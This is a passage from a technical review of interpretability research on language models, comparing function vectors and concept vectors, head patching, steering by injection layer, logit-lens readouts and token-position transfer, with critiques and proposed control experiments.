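Most function-vector studies discard prompts that the model answers incorrectly, but concept vectors give some evidence that the model can still represent the task on those prompts. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) compared 168 open-ended prompts that the model answered correctly with 132 that it answered incorrectly, and found that concept vectors could represent the right concept in both cases.

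The researchers found no format-independent vector for "previous" or "next". Some prompts used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday", while in others the model had to give the letter or word just before or after an asterisk in a row of symbols. The vectors grouped by the kind of list, or by whether the items were words or letters. The researchers interpret this as a limit on the models' abstraction, but it could also reflect a difference between the tasks. Recalling the day after Monday and finding the item next to an asterisk are quite different operations, so a model might do both well without a common representation.

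### What nearly perpendicular vectors can share

Opiełka and colleagues argue that function vectors would have high cosine similarity across prompt formats if they encoded a format-independent concept. They conclude that the vectors encode something narrower, such as "antonym in multiple-choice format", but this doesn't follow from the cosines.

Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part with length F and a task part with length T. The task part is exactly the same in every format, and all the different parts are perpendicular to one another. Then:

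- two tasks in the same format have a cosine of F² / (F² + T²)
- one task in two formats has a cosine of T² / (F² + T²)

These add up to 1. If different tasks in the same format have a cosine of 0.90, the same task in different formats can have a cosine of only 0.10, even if its task part is identical in both. The four vectors in the example at the start of this section have these values. Their RSA score for task was zero, yet vectors for the same task could contain identical task parts.

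Subtracting each format's average from its vectors would reveal such a shared part. In the example, the two antonym vectors would become identical and point in the opposite direction from the two plural vectors. This is the centering described for category vectors, applied to each format separately. It would be easy to run on the existing data.

Some evidence already suggests that part of the vector is shared across prompt formats. Opiełka and colleagues averaged head outputs over prompts in one format and patched them into shuffled prompts in another format. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

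| Averages from | Patched into | Highest AIE of any head | Function-vector heads in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

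None of the top five concept-vector heads appeared in any of these lists. An average from multiple-choice prompts could raise the probability of the right open-ended answer by 23 percentage points, although the two formats' function vectors are nearly perpendicular. The head's output on multiple-choice prompts probably contains something about the concept that the model can also use on open-ended prompts. An average from open-ended prompts had only a tiny effect on multiple-choice answers, perhaps because the model must also match the answer to an option.

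### Steering toward the opposite of "salty"

To compare the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix examples of two tasks, the second of which is always translation into French. Without an added vector, the model usually translates. They added a vector for the other task and measured how much the probability of that task's answer changed.

In one case, the tasks were antonyms and translation, and the query was "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave the first token of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows the largest changes after adding an antonym vector.

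| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 points, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49 points, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet, so the function vector from French prompts produced an antonym in the wrong language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly produced the bracket that comes before the answer letter.

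In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did. The function vectors seem to carry a general signal to use a foreign language, with the prompt determining which one. By contrast, in a test with Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations, concept vectors from English prompts made the model give the Spanish antonym, which was the answer that fit the examples.

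Although concept vectors generalize better across formats, function vectors usually had a larger effect when they came from the same format as the test prompts. Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, so they can strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrates but can't introduce one. To introduce a task, an experimenter needs a function vector from a suitable format.

Opiełka and colleagues also measured consistency by comparing the model's full next-token probabilities after adding vectors from different formats, and found that the probabilities differed less with concept vectors. But this measure favours weak vectors, because a vector with no effect would leave the same probabilities every time. The "salty" example is more convincing because the concept vectors from all three formats had a large effect in the right direction.

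### Removing concept heads, and a comparison with the brain

Patching the concept heads had little effect on the answer, but the heads might still matter. In September 2026, Pinier and colleagues reported the effect of removing them. The task was to continue abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers scored each head by both AIE and RSA, using 1,200 prompts that presented eight patterns in English words, German words or symbols, with and without answer options.

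Pinier and colleagues added a third score based on human brain activity. In an earlier experiment, people looked at a row of seven icons and chose the eighth while electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). The researchers used the signal from the front of the head just after a person's gaze landed on an icon. For each pair of patterns, they measured how much this signal differed, then used RSA to find attention heads whose outputs differed in a similar way.

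Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the brain score had almost no correlation with the patching score (mean 0.02, maximum 0.08). Its correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. This second correlation was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

The researchers then removed heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random heads.

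| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain-matched heads | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The loss from removing concept heads is larger than the patching results would suggest. Part of it may come from losing function-vector heads, since removing a fifth of the model's heads in order of concept score is bound to remove some of those too. Yin and Steinhardt handled the same problem for induction heads by keeping the top function-vector heads, and that test would work here too. Pinier and colleagues also set the heads' outputs to zero instead of to an average, which may have added to the loss.

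Similarity to human behaviour was a poor guide to which heads matter to the model. One group of heads attends to the odd item in a pattern, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, this group's attention correlated with where people looked, yet removing these heads did less damage on average than removing random ones. The comparison with the brain is fairly limited, because eight patterns give only 28 pairs and the human data are a single average over participants.

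### Cosine similarity as a predictor of transfer

If similar vectors have similar effects, a vector extracted with one template should work best on templates whose own vectors resemble it. Nadaf tested this with mean-difference vectors on 12 tasks and six models, extracting a vector with each of eight templates and testing it on the other seven. This gives 56 ordered template pairs per task in each model, or 4,032 in total.

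Nadaf first predicted each pair's accuracy from the task alone, then added the cosine between the two templates' vectors to see how much the prediction improved. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that each prediction explains.

| Model | Task alone | Task and cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Gemma-2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.528 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.402 | 0.410 |
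| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.512 | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.527 | 0.533 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.585 | 0.586 |

The cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation. A vector's accuracy on its own template was a much better predictor of its accuracy on the others, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93. Own-template accuracy varied a lot. In the base version of Llama, the antonym vector reached 92% with "Given the word x, the antonym is" and only 10% with "x has the opposite meaning of".

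The style of the template made no measurable difference either. Nadaf's templates fall into four styles: natural sentences, code-like symbols, questions and formal statements. In base Llama, average accuracy was 42.4% when both templates had the same style and 43.8% when they had different ones. Results were similar in the other five models.

The regression could hide a real relation between similarity and transfer because it appears to pool vectors from all layers. Nadaf counts 4,470 highly similar pairs in base Llama, but each model has only 672 pairs of templates, so each pair must enter several times, presumably once for every layer tested. Vectors from late layers can be very similar and still have little effect, so similarity might predict transfer quite well at the layers where steering works and still appear useless in the pooled regression. Repeating the analysis at one layer per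 task where steering works would settle this.

### Why the two studies differ

Nadaf concludes that function vectors capture an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style, while Opiełka and colleagues conclude that they mix the concept with the format. Several differences between their experiments could explain the disagreement.

| | Opiełka and colleagues | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | Open-ended in two languages, and multiple choice | Eight open-ended templates in English |
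| Vector | Sum of the outputs of selected heads | Mean difference between whole hidden states |
| Test prompts | Examples of two competing tasks | No examples, but the prompt names the task |
| Measure of steering | Change in the answer's probability | Accuracy at the best layer and scale |

The range of formats is probably the most important difference. Changing "The opposite of x is" to "antonym(x) =" doesn't change what the model has to do. With multiple choice, the model must also read the options and find the right letter, and a French prompt requires a different output word. The results are compatible for open-ended prompts, because function vectors for those prompts grouped by concept even across languages.

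The mean difference removes much of the prompt format's effect because both averages come from prompts with the same template. A sum of head outputs keeps that effect, so the two methods would give different results for the same model.

Nadaf's prompts also name the task. If the vectors work partly as a cue to reply at once with a single word, that cue would transfer perfectly to every other template. Nadaf's transfer results are therefore weaker evidence for an abstract task representation than they appear. Opiełka and colleagues' steering prompts are a harder test, because the vector has to favour one task over another.

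In these studies, similarity between vectors was a poor predictor of whether one would work in place of another. Nadaf found highly similar vectors that failed to transfer, and Opiełka and colleagues found heads whose outputs worked across formats even though the function vectors were nearly perpendicular. Clustering by format is therefore not enough to predict that a vector will fail in other formats.

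An experiment combining the two designs could test these explanations. It would compute mean differences and head sums in all three of Opiełka's formats and inject both into zero-shot prompts that don't name the task. Vectors for other tasks would be the control.

### Instructions with similar wording

The studies so far treat wording as a small set of formats, but it can also vary by degrees, as it does between instructions. In *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) gave models that process video and text the same film clips with 13 different instructions, such as "Caption the video in a short sentence" and "What is unusual about this video?" Their main aim was to predict the brain activity of people watching the films, but they also tested whether the models organise the instructions by wording or by task.

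One study used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether instructions with similar meanings also had similar hidden states in Qwen-2.5-VL. It measured similarity in meaning with a text-embedding model and tested both the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-VL. At layer 25 of 29, the correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.78 in the pre-trained version and 0.14 in the instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned result was not significant in a permutation test with 10,000 label shuffles.

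This is good evidence that the instruction-tuned model's states depend less on the text of the instruction. Oota and colleagues go further and conclude that the states are organised more by task, based on the adjusted Rand index. The instruction-tuned model's scores were:

| Layer | ARI with task categories | ARI with groups of similar wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.003 | −0.132 | 0.129 |
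| 14 | 0.010 | −0.132 | 0.142 |
| 25 | 0.042 | −0.132 | 0.174 |

Most of the difference the researchers emphasise comes from the negative score for wording. Agreement with task categories is almost exactly at chance level at every layer. The results suggest that instruction tuning weakened the grouping by wording, but they don't show that grouping by task replaced it.

Oota and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the model's reply, whereas function-vector studies use the last token of the prompt. Some of the gap between 0.78 and 0.14 could also come from the two versions of the model writing quite different replies to the same instruction. Comparing their states at the end of the instruction, before either has written anything, would avoid this problem.

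### Human judgments of similarity

With same-task labels, all pairs of different tasks count as equally different. People make finer distinctions. For example, they judge the relation in black : white to be closer to happy : sad than to happy : joyful. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors* (Kang, Wu and Lu, 2026) compared models with such judgments from two psychology experiments by Ichien, Lu and Holyoak (2022).

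They also fine-tuned the extracted function vectors on small sets of word pairs, with as few as ten pairs for some relations. This raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy on a set of simple tasks from 54.1% to 87.2%.

For the comparison with people, the researchers prompted the model with a word pair followed by an empty second pair. They injected a vector at layer 12, recorded the attention heads' activity at layer 13, and measured how much that activity differed between word pairs. The table shows how these differences correlate with the human judgments.

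| Model | Experiment | No vector | Original FV | Fine-tuned FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1 | 0.574 | 0.778 | 0.807 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2 | 0.584 | 0.730 | 0.822 |
| GPT-J | 1 | 0.423 | 0.779 | 0.788 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 0.611 | 0.668 | 0.831 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.730 | 0.658 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.670 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0.620 | 0.645 | 0.749 |

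The fine-tuned vectors gave the closest match in every case. The original vectors improved the match in seven of the eight comparisons but worsened it for Llama 2 in the second experiment. The gain from fine-tuning was small in the first experiment and larger in the second.

Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the fine-tuned vectors represent relations in a more human way. But the similarities were measured between activations after injection, and adding the vectors may itself explain part of the match with human judgments. If each word pair received the vector for its own relation, pairs with the same relation had the same vector added, which would make their activations more alike whatever the vector contained. People also judge such pairs to be similar, so the correlation would rise. The original vectors, each shared by a whole family of relations, did produce activations that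 grouped tightly by family. Injecting one random vector of realistic length per relation would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect. A more direct test would compare the vectors themselves with the human judgments, without running the model.

Kang and colleagues mapped the fine-tuned vectors themselves and found grammatical relations in one region and relations of meaning in another. The vectors in the grammatical region come from two datasets, by Google and Microsoft, and those in the other region come from Todd's tasks and a dataset of abstract relations. The source of the word pairs is therefore a confound, as prompt format was, and may be what separates the regions. A few relations could settle this, because Todd's tasks include plurals and the past tense, which are grammatical, and the Google dataset includes national currencies, which are not. If the map reflects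 the kind of relation, the vectors for plurals and the past tense should lie in the grammatical region and the vector for currencies outside it.

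## Following a task through the layers

Most of the comparisons so far used activations from one layer at a time, but a model builds its answer over dozens of layers. Researchers have several ways to measure where among these layers the model represents the task, and the results can be quite different. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Nadaf's past-tense vectors worked best at about layer 14 on average, but the answer became readable only at layer 24. The results differ because each method measures a different event. Attention heads write task information at the last token, later layers use it, and the answer forms later still.

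### The layers where the heads write

Plotting the AIE of every head against its layer shows where useful information arrives at the last token. The highest AIE in each layer highlights single strong heads, while the sum over the layer's heads also highlights layers with many weak ones. GPT-J should peak in the early-middle layers on either measure, since nine of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected are in layers 8 to 15.

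A peak in AIE means that heads in that layer write something that makes the right answer more likely. The model must already have the information at an earlier layer, because these heads collect it from the answers in the examples. The peak doesn't show where the model uses the information. AIE includes every later effect of a head's output, so a head in layer 8 can get a high score because of its effect on layer 20.

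### Accuracy by injection layer

To plot accuracy by layer, the experimenter adds the vector after layer l, measures accuracy on the test prompts, and repeats this for every layer. Todd and colleagues did this with zero-shot prompts in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and all three sizes of Llama 2. On most tasks, the vector had strong effects in the early and middle layers and almost none in the late ones. The effects were strongest in the largest models, where they also fell most sharply.

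| Model | Layers in total | Where accuracy falls | Share of the depth | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Around layers 20–25 | 50–63% | 15–20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | After layer 48 | 60% | 32 |

The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so a vector added at layer 3 is normally still there at layer 12. High accuracy at layer 3 shows only that some of the layers after it can use the vector. A drop in accuracy between neighbouring layers is more informative. Layer 12 can use a vector added after layer 11, but not one added after layer 12. If accuracy were 78% in the first case and 40% in the second, layer 12 would probably be doing something important with the vector.

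In an ordinary run, the model may not have the whole function vector at the layer where injection works best. In GPT-J, for example, injecting the vector at layer 9 supplies the outputs of heads in later layers before the model would normally produce them.

A function vector stays the same wherever it is added, so its curve depends only on how well the remaining layers can use it. Experimenters extract vectors such as layer averages and mean differences again at every layer, so the curves for these vectors also depend on whether the last token holds the task information at that layer. A layer average from layer 2 may fail because the last token doesn't hold that information yet, and one from layer 25 may fail because the remaining layers can't use it.

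#### What the late fall shows

Todd and colleagues infer from the fall that later layers must act on the vector. Suppose they ignored it and added the same outputs as usual. The final hidden state would then be

h_L + v

where h_L is the final state without the injection. This sum is the same whichever layer the vector v was added at, so accuracy would be the same too, and the curve would be flat. As a contrast, they cite word-vector offsets studied by Merullo and colleagues, which work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones.

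The argument is good evidence against a purely direct effect on the output, but it doesn't identify which layers perform the necessary computation. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers components in the middle of the network. The task might instead need a certain amount of further computation that almost any layers could provide, in which case a late injection would fail because too few layers remain.

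If a task needed a fixed number of layers, accuracy should fall at about the same distance from the end in both sizes of Llama 2 in the table. It falls with 15 to 20 layers left in the smaller model and 32 left in the larger one, which is some evidence that the position of the drop is closer to a fixed fraction of the model's depth. But the larger model may need more layers because it spreads the same computation over more of them.

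Late injection could also fail because of the vector's size. Each layer normalises the hidden state before using it, so if the state grows from layer to layer, a vector of fixed length has less and less influence on the next layer's input. This would not reconcile the failure with a purely direct effect, because the vector would make up the same share of the final state wherever it was added. But it could make late layers seem less able to use the vector than they are. Scaling the vector in proportion to the state's typical length at each layer would control for this.

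The trained vectors of Yang and colleagues worked even in late layers, but they may have done so by directly promoting the answer words.

Subtracting the vector later in the same run could distinguish the two readings. An experimenter would add v after layer l and subtract it after layer l + 10, so that only the ten layers in between receive it, then move this window through the network. If particular middle layers are needed to turn the vector into the answer, accuracy should be high only when the window covers them. If any ten layers are enough, accuracy should stay high until the window is too late for the answer to form. A vector with only a direct effect would have no effect in any window, because the subtraction would cancel it.

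#### Tasks with flat curves

The fall is less clear for extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on 22 further tasks, mainly extractive, and found that accuracy changed little with the injection layer, although it often peaked in the middle. By their own argument, a direct effect would produce a flat curve.

A direct effect is plausible for some of these tasks. A vector might pick the fruit from a list of animals just by promoting fruit words in general, because the list has already made one of them likely. Choosing the first item is harder to explain this way, since the answer could be any word. Perhaps that task needs only a late copying step, which would also allow late injection to work. But in Llama 2, accuracy on the extractive tasks fell in later layers, so the explanation may depend on the model as much as on the task.

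### When the answer becomes readable

The next curve measures a result of the computation by plotting how often the logit lens ranks the right answer in its top ten at each layer. Nadaf counts the answer as readable from the first layer where this share reaches 10%.

In the four tasks that Nadaf plots as representative, steering peaked between layers 2 and 8, and the answers became readable between layers 28 and 32. Across the whole study, answers mostly first became readable between layers 22 and 36. The paper's headline gap of more than 20 layers comes from these results, but the gap varies a lot between tasks. In base Llama, the best layer for antonyms was 11 on average, and the past-tense example at the start of this section has a gap of about 10. The models also differ in depth, so layer 22 is about two thirds of the way through Llama or Mistral, which have 32 layers, but only about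 halfway through Gemma, which has 42.

If a vector works by starting a computation in later layers, the answer will normally become readable some way after the best layer for adding the vector, so a gap in this direction is not surprising. Nadaf takes the gap as support for the view that the vector encodes a process rather than an answer, but it would also fit a vector containing part of the answer in a form that later layers have to convert.

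The reported best layers are also less precise than they look. On several tasks, Nadaf's vectors reached 100% accuracy on 50 test prompts, possibly at more than one layer. If so, the choice between the tied layers is arbitrary, and always taking the first would make steering seem to peak earlier than it does. Reporting every layer with accuracy within a few points of the best would avoid this.

The vectors may also work in early layers partly because they only cue the model to give a short answer immediately. The model could plausibly form this cue at the last token within a few layers, based on the layout of the examples.

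#### Different readers, different layers

The first layer where an answer can be read also depends on the method used to read it, since the logit lens can miss an answer held in another form. When base Llama had to name a word's category, the logit lens found almost no answers at any layer, but Nadaf's trained probe did best at layer 6 of 32.

Finding the category with a probe at layer 6 doesn't show that the model has worked it out by then. The hidden state may contain only the word "dog", while the probe has learned from other animals that such words go with "animal". The control probe can't rule this out, because its answers are assigned at random and so have no such pattern to learn. The logit lens may therefore detect an answer later than the model computes it, and a probe may detect it earlier.

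#### Copying the whole state

Nadaf also copied hidden states between runs steered with a vector from the right template and runs steered with one from the wrong template, and measured how much accuracy recovered. Recovery peaked at layers 12–18 in base Llama, 24–32 in Llama Instruct, 14–22 in Mistral and 22–36 in Gemma.

The paper's numbers don't support its claim that these are the same layers where injection works best. In Llama Instruct, the best injection layer for the past tense was 13.8 on average, well before layer 24. We should expect a difference, because a copied state contains everything the first run has computed at that position, which near the end of the network includes the answer. This kind of patching can therefore succeed at layers where adding a task vector fails, so a late peak doesn't show that the model represents the task late.

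### Similarity to a category at each layer

An experimenter can also plot ELIA's category scores across layers by building separate category averages for each layer and computing the centered cosines there. Raw cosines would be misleading, because the similarity between unrelated activations also changes with depth. In a model like GPT-2, they could rise in the last layers for every prompt and category. The experimenter can summarize the scores simply by counting how often the right category ranks first at each layer. A peak then shows where prompts from different categories are easiest to tell apart, which may be because of their wording, but it doesn't show that later layers use the difference.

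Eidt and Feldhus compute the category match only at the last layer. A match there is weak evidence about the middle layers, because every later layer adds something to the state. Suppose two prompts have the perpendicular states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the middle of the network, and later layers add (5, 5) to both. The final states are (6, 5) and (5, 6), with a cosine of 0.98, and all of that similarity comes from the later layers. They might have added it because both prompts call for the same kind of next word. Two prompts can also share a task in the middle layers but end with different answers, and so have quite different final states.

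### Activation length and the size of each change

ELIA has a separate view of what Eidt and Feldhus call layer evolution, which they base on the norm, or length, of the hidden state, ‖hₗ‖, and the size of the changes between layers. The usual measure of change is the length of what a layer adds,

‖hₗ − hₗ₋₁‖

which can be large even when the norm stays the same. If the state moves from (3, 0) to (0, 3), its length is 3 both times, but the change has a length of about 4.2.

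The norm usually grows with depth for reasons that have nothing to do with a particular task. If layer l adds uₗ, then

‖hₗ‖² = ‖hₗ₋₁‖² + ‖uₗ‖² + 2 hₗ₋₁ · uₗ

If the added vector is perpendicular to the existing state, the last term is zero and the state gets longer regardless of what the layer has added. The table shows an invented example in which the state starts at length 10 and every layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 10.

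| After layer | Length of the state | Size of the change | Change relative to the previous length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 14.1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 10 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 10 | 0.50 |

Every layer here makes a change of the same size, but the vector's length rises and the relative change falls. Someone could therefore describe the same run as building up, steady or settling down, depending on whether they looked at the length, the change or the relative change.

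A task component can also appear without changing the norm much. If the state has a length of 100 and a layer adds a perpendicular task component of length 5, the new length is 100.12. That component might determine the answer, but the increase would be too small to see on a chart. A small change may also be the sum of two large outputs that cancel each other. A large change is just as hard to interpret, because the layer may be adding something that every prompt receives, such as preparation for the output step.

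Length is also a poor guide to the quality of a task vector. Li and colleagues compared vectors from prompts with different numbers of examples, taking them all from the same layer because lengths differ between layers. As the number of examples grew, the vectors tended to get shorter in Gemma 3 models and longer in some Qwen3 models. More examples generally made the vectors more effective in both families, so neither an increase nor a decrease in length indicates a stronger task representation. Nadaf's vectors had average lengths of 277–283 in the two Gemma models and 10–21 in the Llama and Mistral models. In all six models, the correlation between length and transfer to other templates was between −0.09 and 0.13.

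#### Distance from the final state

The tuned lens, which adjusts each layer's state to resemble the final one, gives another measure of change. Nadaf found that this adjustment reduced the remaining error by a larger percentage at later layers in every model, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.91. Nadaf interprets this as a mismatch with the output format that grows with depth.

But a percentage reduction depends on the starting error. Suppose the adjustment lowers the error from 100 to 95 in an early layer and from 10 to 7 in a late one. The reduction is 5% in the early layer and 30% in the late one, although the late layer was already much closer to the final state before the adjustment. Plotting the error itself would show whether the mismatch grows or shrinks across layers.

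#### Connecting the curve to a task

ELIA's explanations of layer evolution passed every check against the recorded numbers, but so could an explanation of a meaningless prompt, because a string of random words also has a norm at every layer. To tie such a curve to a task, an experimenter can average the hidden states for each task and measure how far the averages lie from their common mean:

rₗ = ‖h̄ₗᵗ − h̄ₗ‖ / ‖h̄ₗ‖

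Here h̄ₗᵗ is the average state for task t after layer l, and h̄ₗ is the mean over all tasks. The formula removes the growth that the tasks share, but not differences in vocabulary. Comparing tasks with the same inputs, such as naming the next or the previous day of the week, would remove most of these. An intervention would still be needed to show where the difference between states affects the model's output, because the curve only shows where the states differ.

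### Position in the prompt

All the curves so far come from the last token. A model also has a hidden state at every earlier position, and the task may be easier to find at some of them than at others. Li and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main tests in three Qwen3 models.

They ran two tests at each position. To test whether the hidden state identifies the task, they trained a linear classifier to tell 14 simple tasks apart, using 100 states per task and keeping a quarter of them for testing. To test whether the state can transfer the task, they copied it into a zero-shot prompt, following Hendel's method.

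Besides the colon just before the answer, they tested the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A". They inserted each state into the same kind of token in the new prompt and chose the best layer separately for each kind. They searched every third layer in the two smaller Gemma models and every sixth in the largest, so they could locate a peak only roughly.

Once the prompt contained one complete example, the classifier identified the task almost perfectly from nearly every formatting token. In the other test, only the colon before the answer transferred the task for most tasks, and the other tokens restored almost no accuracy. The few exceptions included naming the company behind a product and choosing the first word in a list. Li and colleagues suspect that these exceptions arise partly because some answers begin with the same token as the input.

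The classifier could have recognised some tasks from their vocabulary, since only one task has a list of countries as its inputs. It still did well on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary. However, some of those tasks differ in list length or in the number of words in the answer, so the classifier may have relied partly on those differences.

Li and colleagues describe the result as an "inert" sensitivity to the task throughout the prompt and an active, "just-in-time" representation before the answer. The two are not entirely separate. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained only on the other formatting tokens also worked at the colon before the answer. It was always right on tasks outside the list group and 74.5% accurate on the list tasks, where chance was about 6%. Copying the state of the colon after "Q" to the position just before the answer could also restore some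 accuracy. A token that fails to transfer to its counterpart may therefore still carry usable task information, particularly if the model spreads that information over several positions.

#### How much of a task one position covers

In one of the mixed tasks, the model must translate the first word into French and give the opposite of the second, so the answer to "liberal, continue" is "libéral, stop". The state at the colon before the answer supported only the first part of the answer, even when the model could do the whole task from examples.

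Li and colleagues then looked for the later parts at the commas within the answer. They replaced the state at a comma in the zero-shot run with a state from an eight-example prompt, taken from either the colon before the answer or the matching comma. The table shows accuracy on the part that follows the comma, averaged over the mixed tasks.

| Model | State from the colon | State from the matching comma |
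|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

The model seems to form a usable representation of the second part shortly before using it. Accuracy on any later parts stayed below 2%, so the representation at each comma also covers only a short stretch. Accuracies are lower than for the same tasks on their own, possibly because the full representation is spread over the comma and the earlier colon.

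The colon may still hold some information about what comes later. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the colon's states for a single antonym, for three antonyms in a row and for an antonym followed by another task were similar but distinguishable. The difference might come from a plan for the rest of the answer or from the different vocabulary in the prompts.

On some tasks that treat a list as a whole, a single state at the colon supported the entire answer, so a single state's coverage is not always limited. But when an answer has independent parts, a vector read at one position can fail even if the model represents every part of the task at some point.

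#### Function vectors on Gemma 3

Li and colleagues repeated the tests with function vectors, choosing heads separately for each task and keeping 16 to 80, depending on the model. In Qwen3, the results matched those from Hendel's method. The vectors worked mainly when taken from the colon before the answer, and they covered only short stretches of the mixed tasks. In Gemma 3, Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to restore a task on zero-shot prompts, so the evidence that the two methods agree comes only from Qwen3.

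They suspect Gemma 3's normalisation and the growing length of its hidden states, which may leave an unscaled vector too short to have an effect in later layers. This would explain why Hendel's method works in the same models, since it replaces the whole state with one that already has the right length. It also fits the large scaling factors that Wang and colleagues tried in Gemma 2. But Hendel's method also copies the outputs of the MLPs and every other head, and the task information may depend on some of those. If a longer function vector worked in Gemma 3, length would be the likely explanation. If it failed at every scale, the selected heads would probably be missing some of the task information.

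### What each measurement can answer

| Measurement | Question it answers | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| AIE of the heads in each layer | Where do heads write helpful information at the last token? | The model first forms the task there, or uses it there |
| Accuracy by injection layer | How late can the rest of the model still use this vector? | The best layer is where the task normally appears |
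| Recovery after copying the whole state | By which layer does the state hold enough to change the answer? | The state holds only the task at that layer |
| First layer with a readable answer | When can this particular reader recover the answer? | The model has no information about the answer before then |
| Category similarity at each layer | Where do prompts from different categories differ most? | The model uses the category there, or a match in the last layer also holds in the middle |
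| Activation length | How long is the hidden state? | A longer state means a stronger task representation |
| Size of change between layers | How much does each layer alter the state? | The layer with the largest change performs the task |
| Transfer from each token position | Which single states can bring the task to a new prompt? | Other positions contain nothing about the task |

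## Factual recall: the country and capital task worked through

To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to combine a subject (France) with a relation (capital of) to produce an answer (Paris). A function vector can supply the relation but not the individual fact. Suppose a head's output on a prompt about country c is r + e(c), where r is the same for every country and e(c) is specific to one. Averaging over N prompts gives

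ā = r + (1/N) Σ e(c)

The second term blends many countries and is the same whether the next query is France or Japan. It may raise the probability of cities in general, but it can't favour Paris for one query and Tokyo for the other.

The individual capitals must come from the model's own weights, because the best of Adler and colleagues' capital vectors also worked for countries missing from the extraction prompts. If a vector held a table of capitals for later layers to look up, the table would have no entries for those countries.

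It is harder to tell whether the vector carries the relation or only the type of answer, because every right answer is a city. "Capital of" and "largest city of" both call for a city, but the right answers differ for Australia, Brazil and Turkey. In Todd's South Africa example, the vector raised the probability of Pretoria more than that of Johannesburg or Cape Town, which suggests that it carries the relation, but this is only one country. Scoring the vector separately on countries whose capital is not their largest city would be an easy way to check.

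### The original account of recall

Most current work on factual recall builds on four studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) added noise to the subject so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored hidden states from the normal run one at a time. Restoring the state at the subject's last token could bring the answer back, and the middle-layer MLPs at that token were particularly important. Meng and colleagues also changed individual facts by editing the weights of one of these MLPs. Many researchers came to think that models store facts in the middle-layer MLPs.

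Geva and colleagues (2023) studied how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They blocked attention between chosen positions, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, summarise the resulting account with the prompt "The capital of France is":

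1. The model enriches the hidden state at "France" with attributes of the country, which might include its language and continent as well as its capital.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last token.
3. The last token extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the state at "France".

A function vector would act at the second step. In a prompt with worked examples, the relation comes from the examples rather than the words "capital of", and the selected heads write it at the last token. Adding the vector to a new prompt would replace the second step, and the model would still carry out the other two.

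Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that a linear formula often approximates the route from subject to answer:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject, o is the representation of the answer, and each relation has its own matrix W and vector b. The matrix picks out the part of the subject's state that matters for the relation, while b adds the same shift for every subject. A function vector also adds the same shift for every subject, so the model's later layers have to pick out the relevant part of the subject's state, as W does here.

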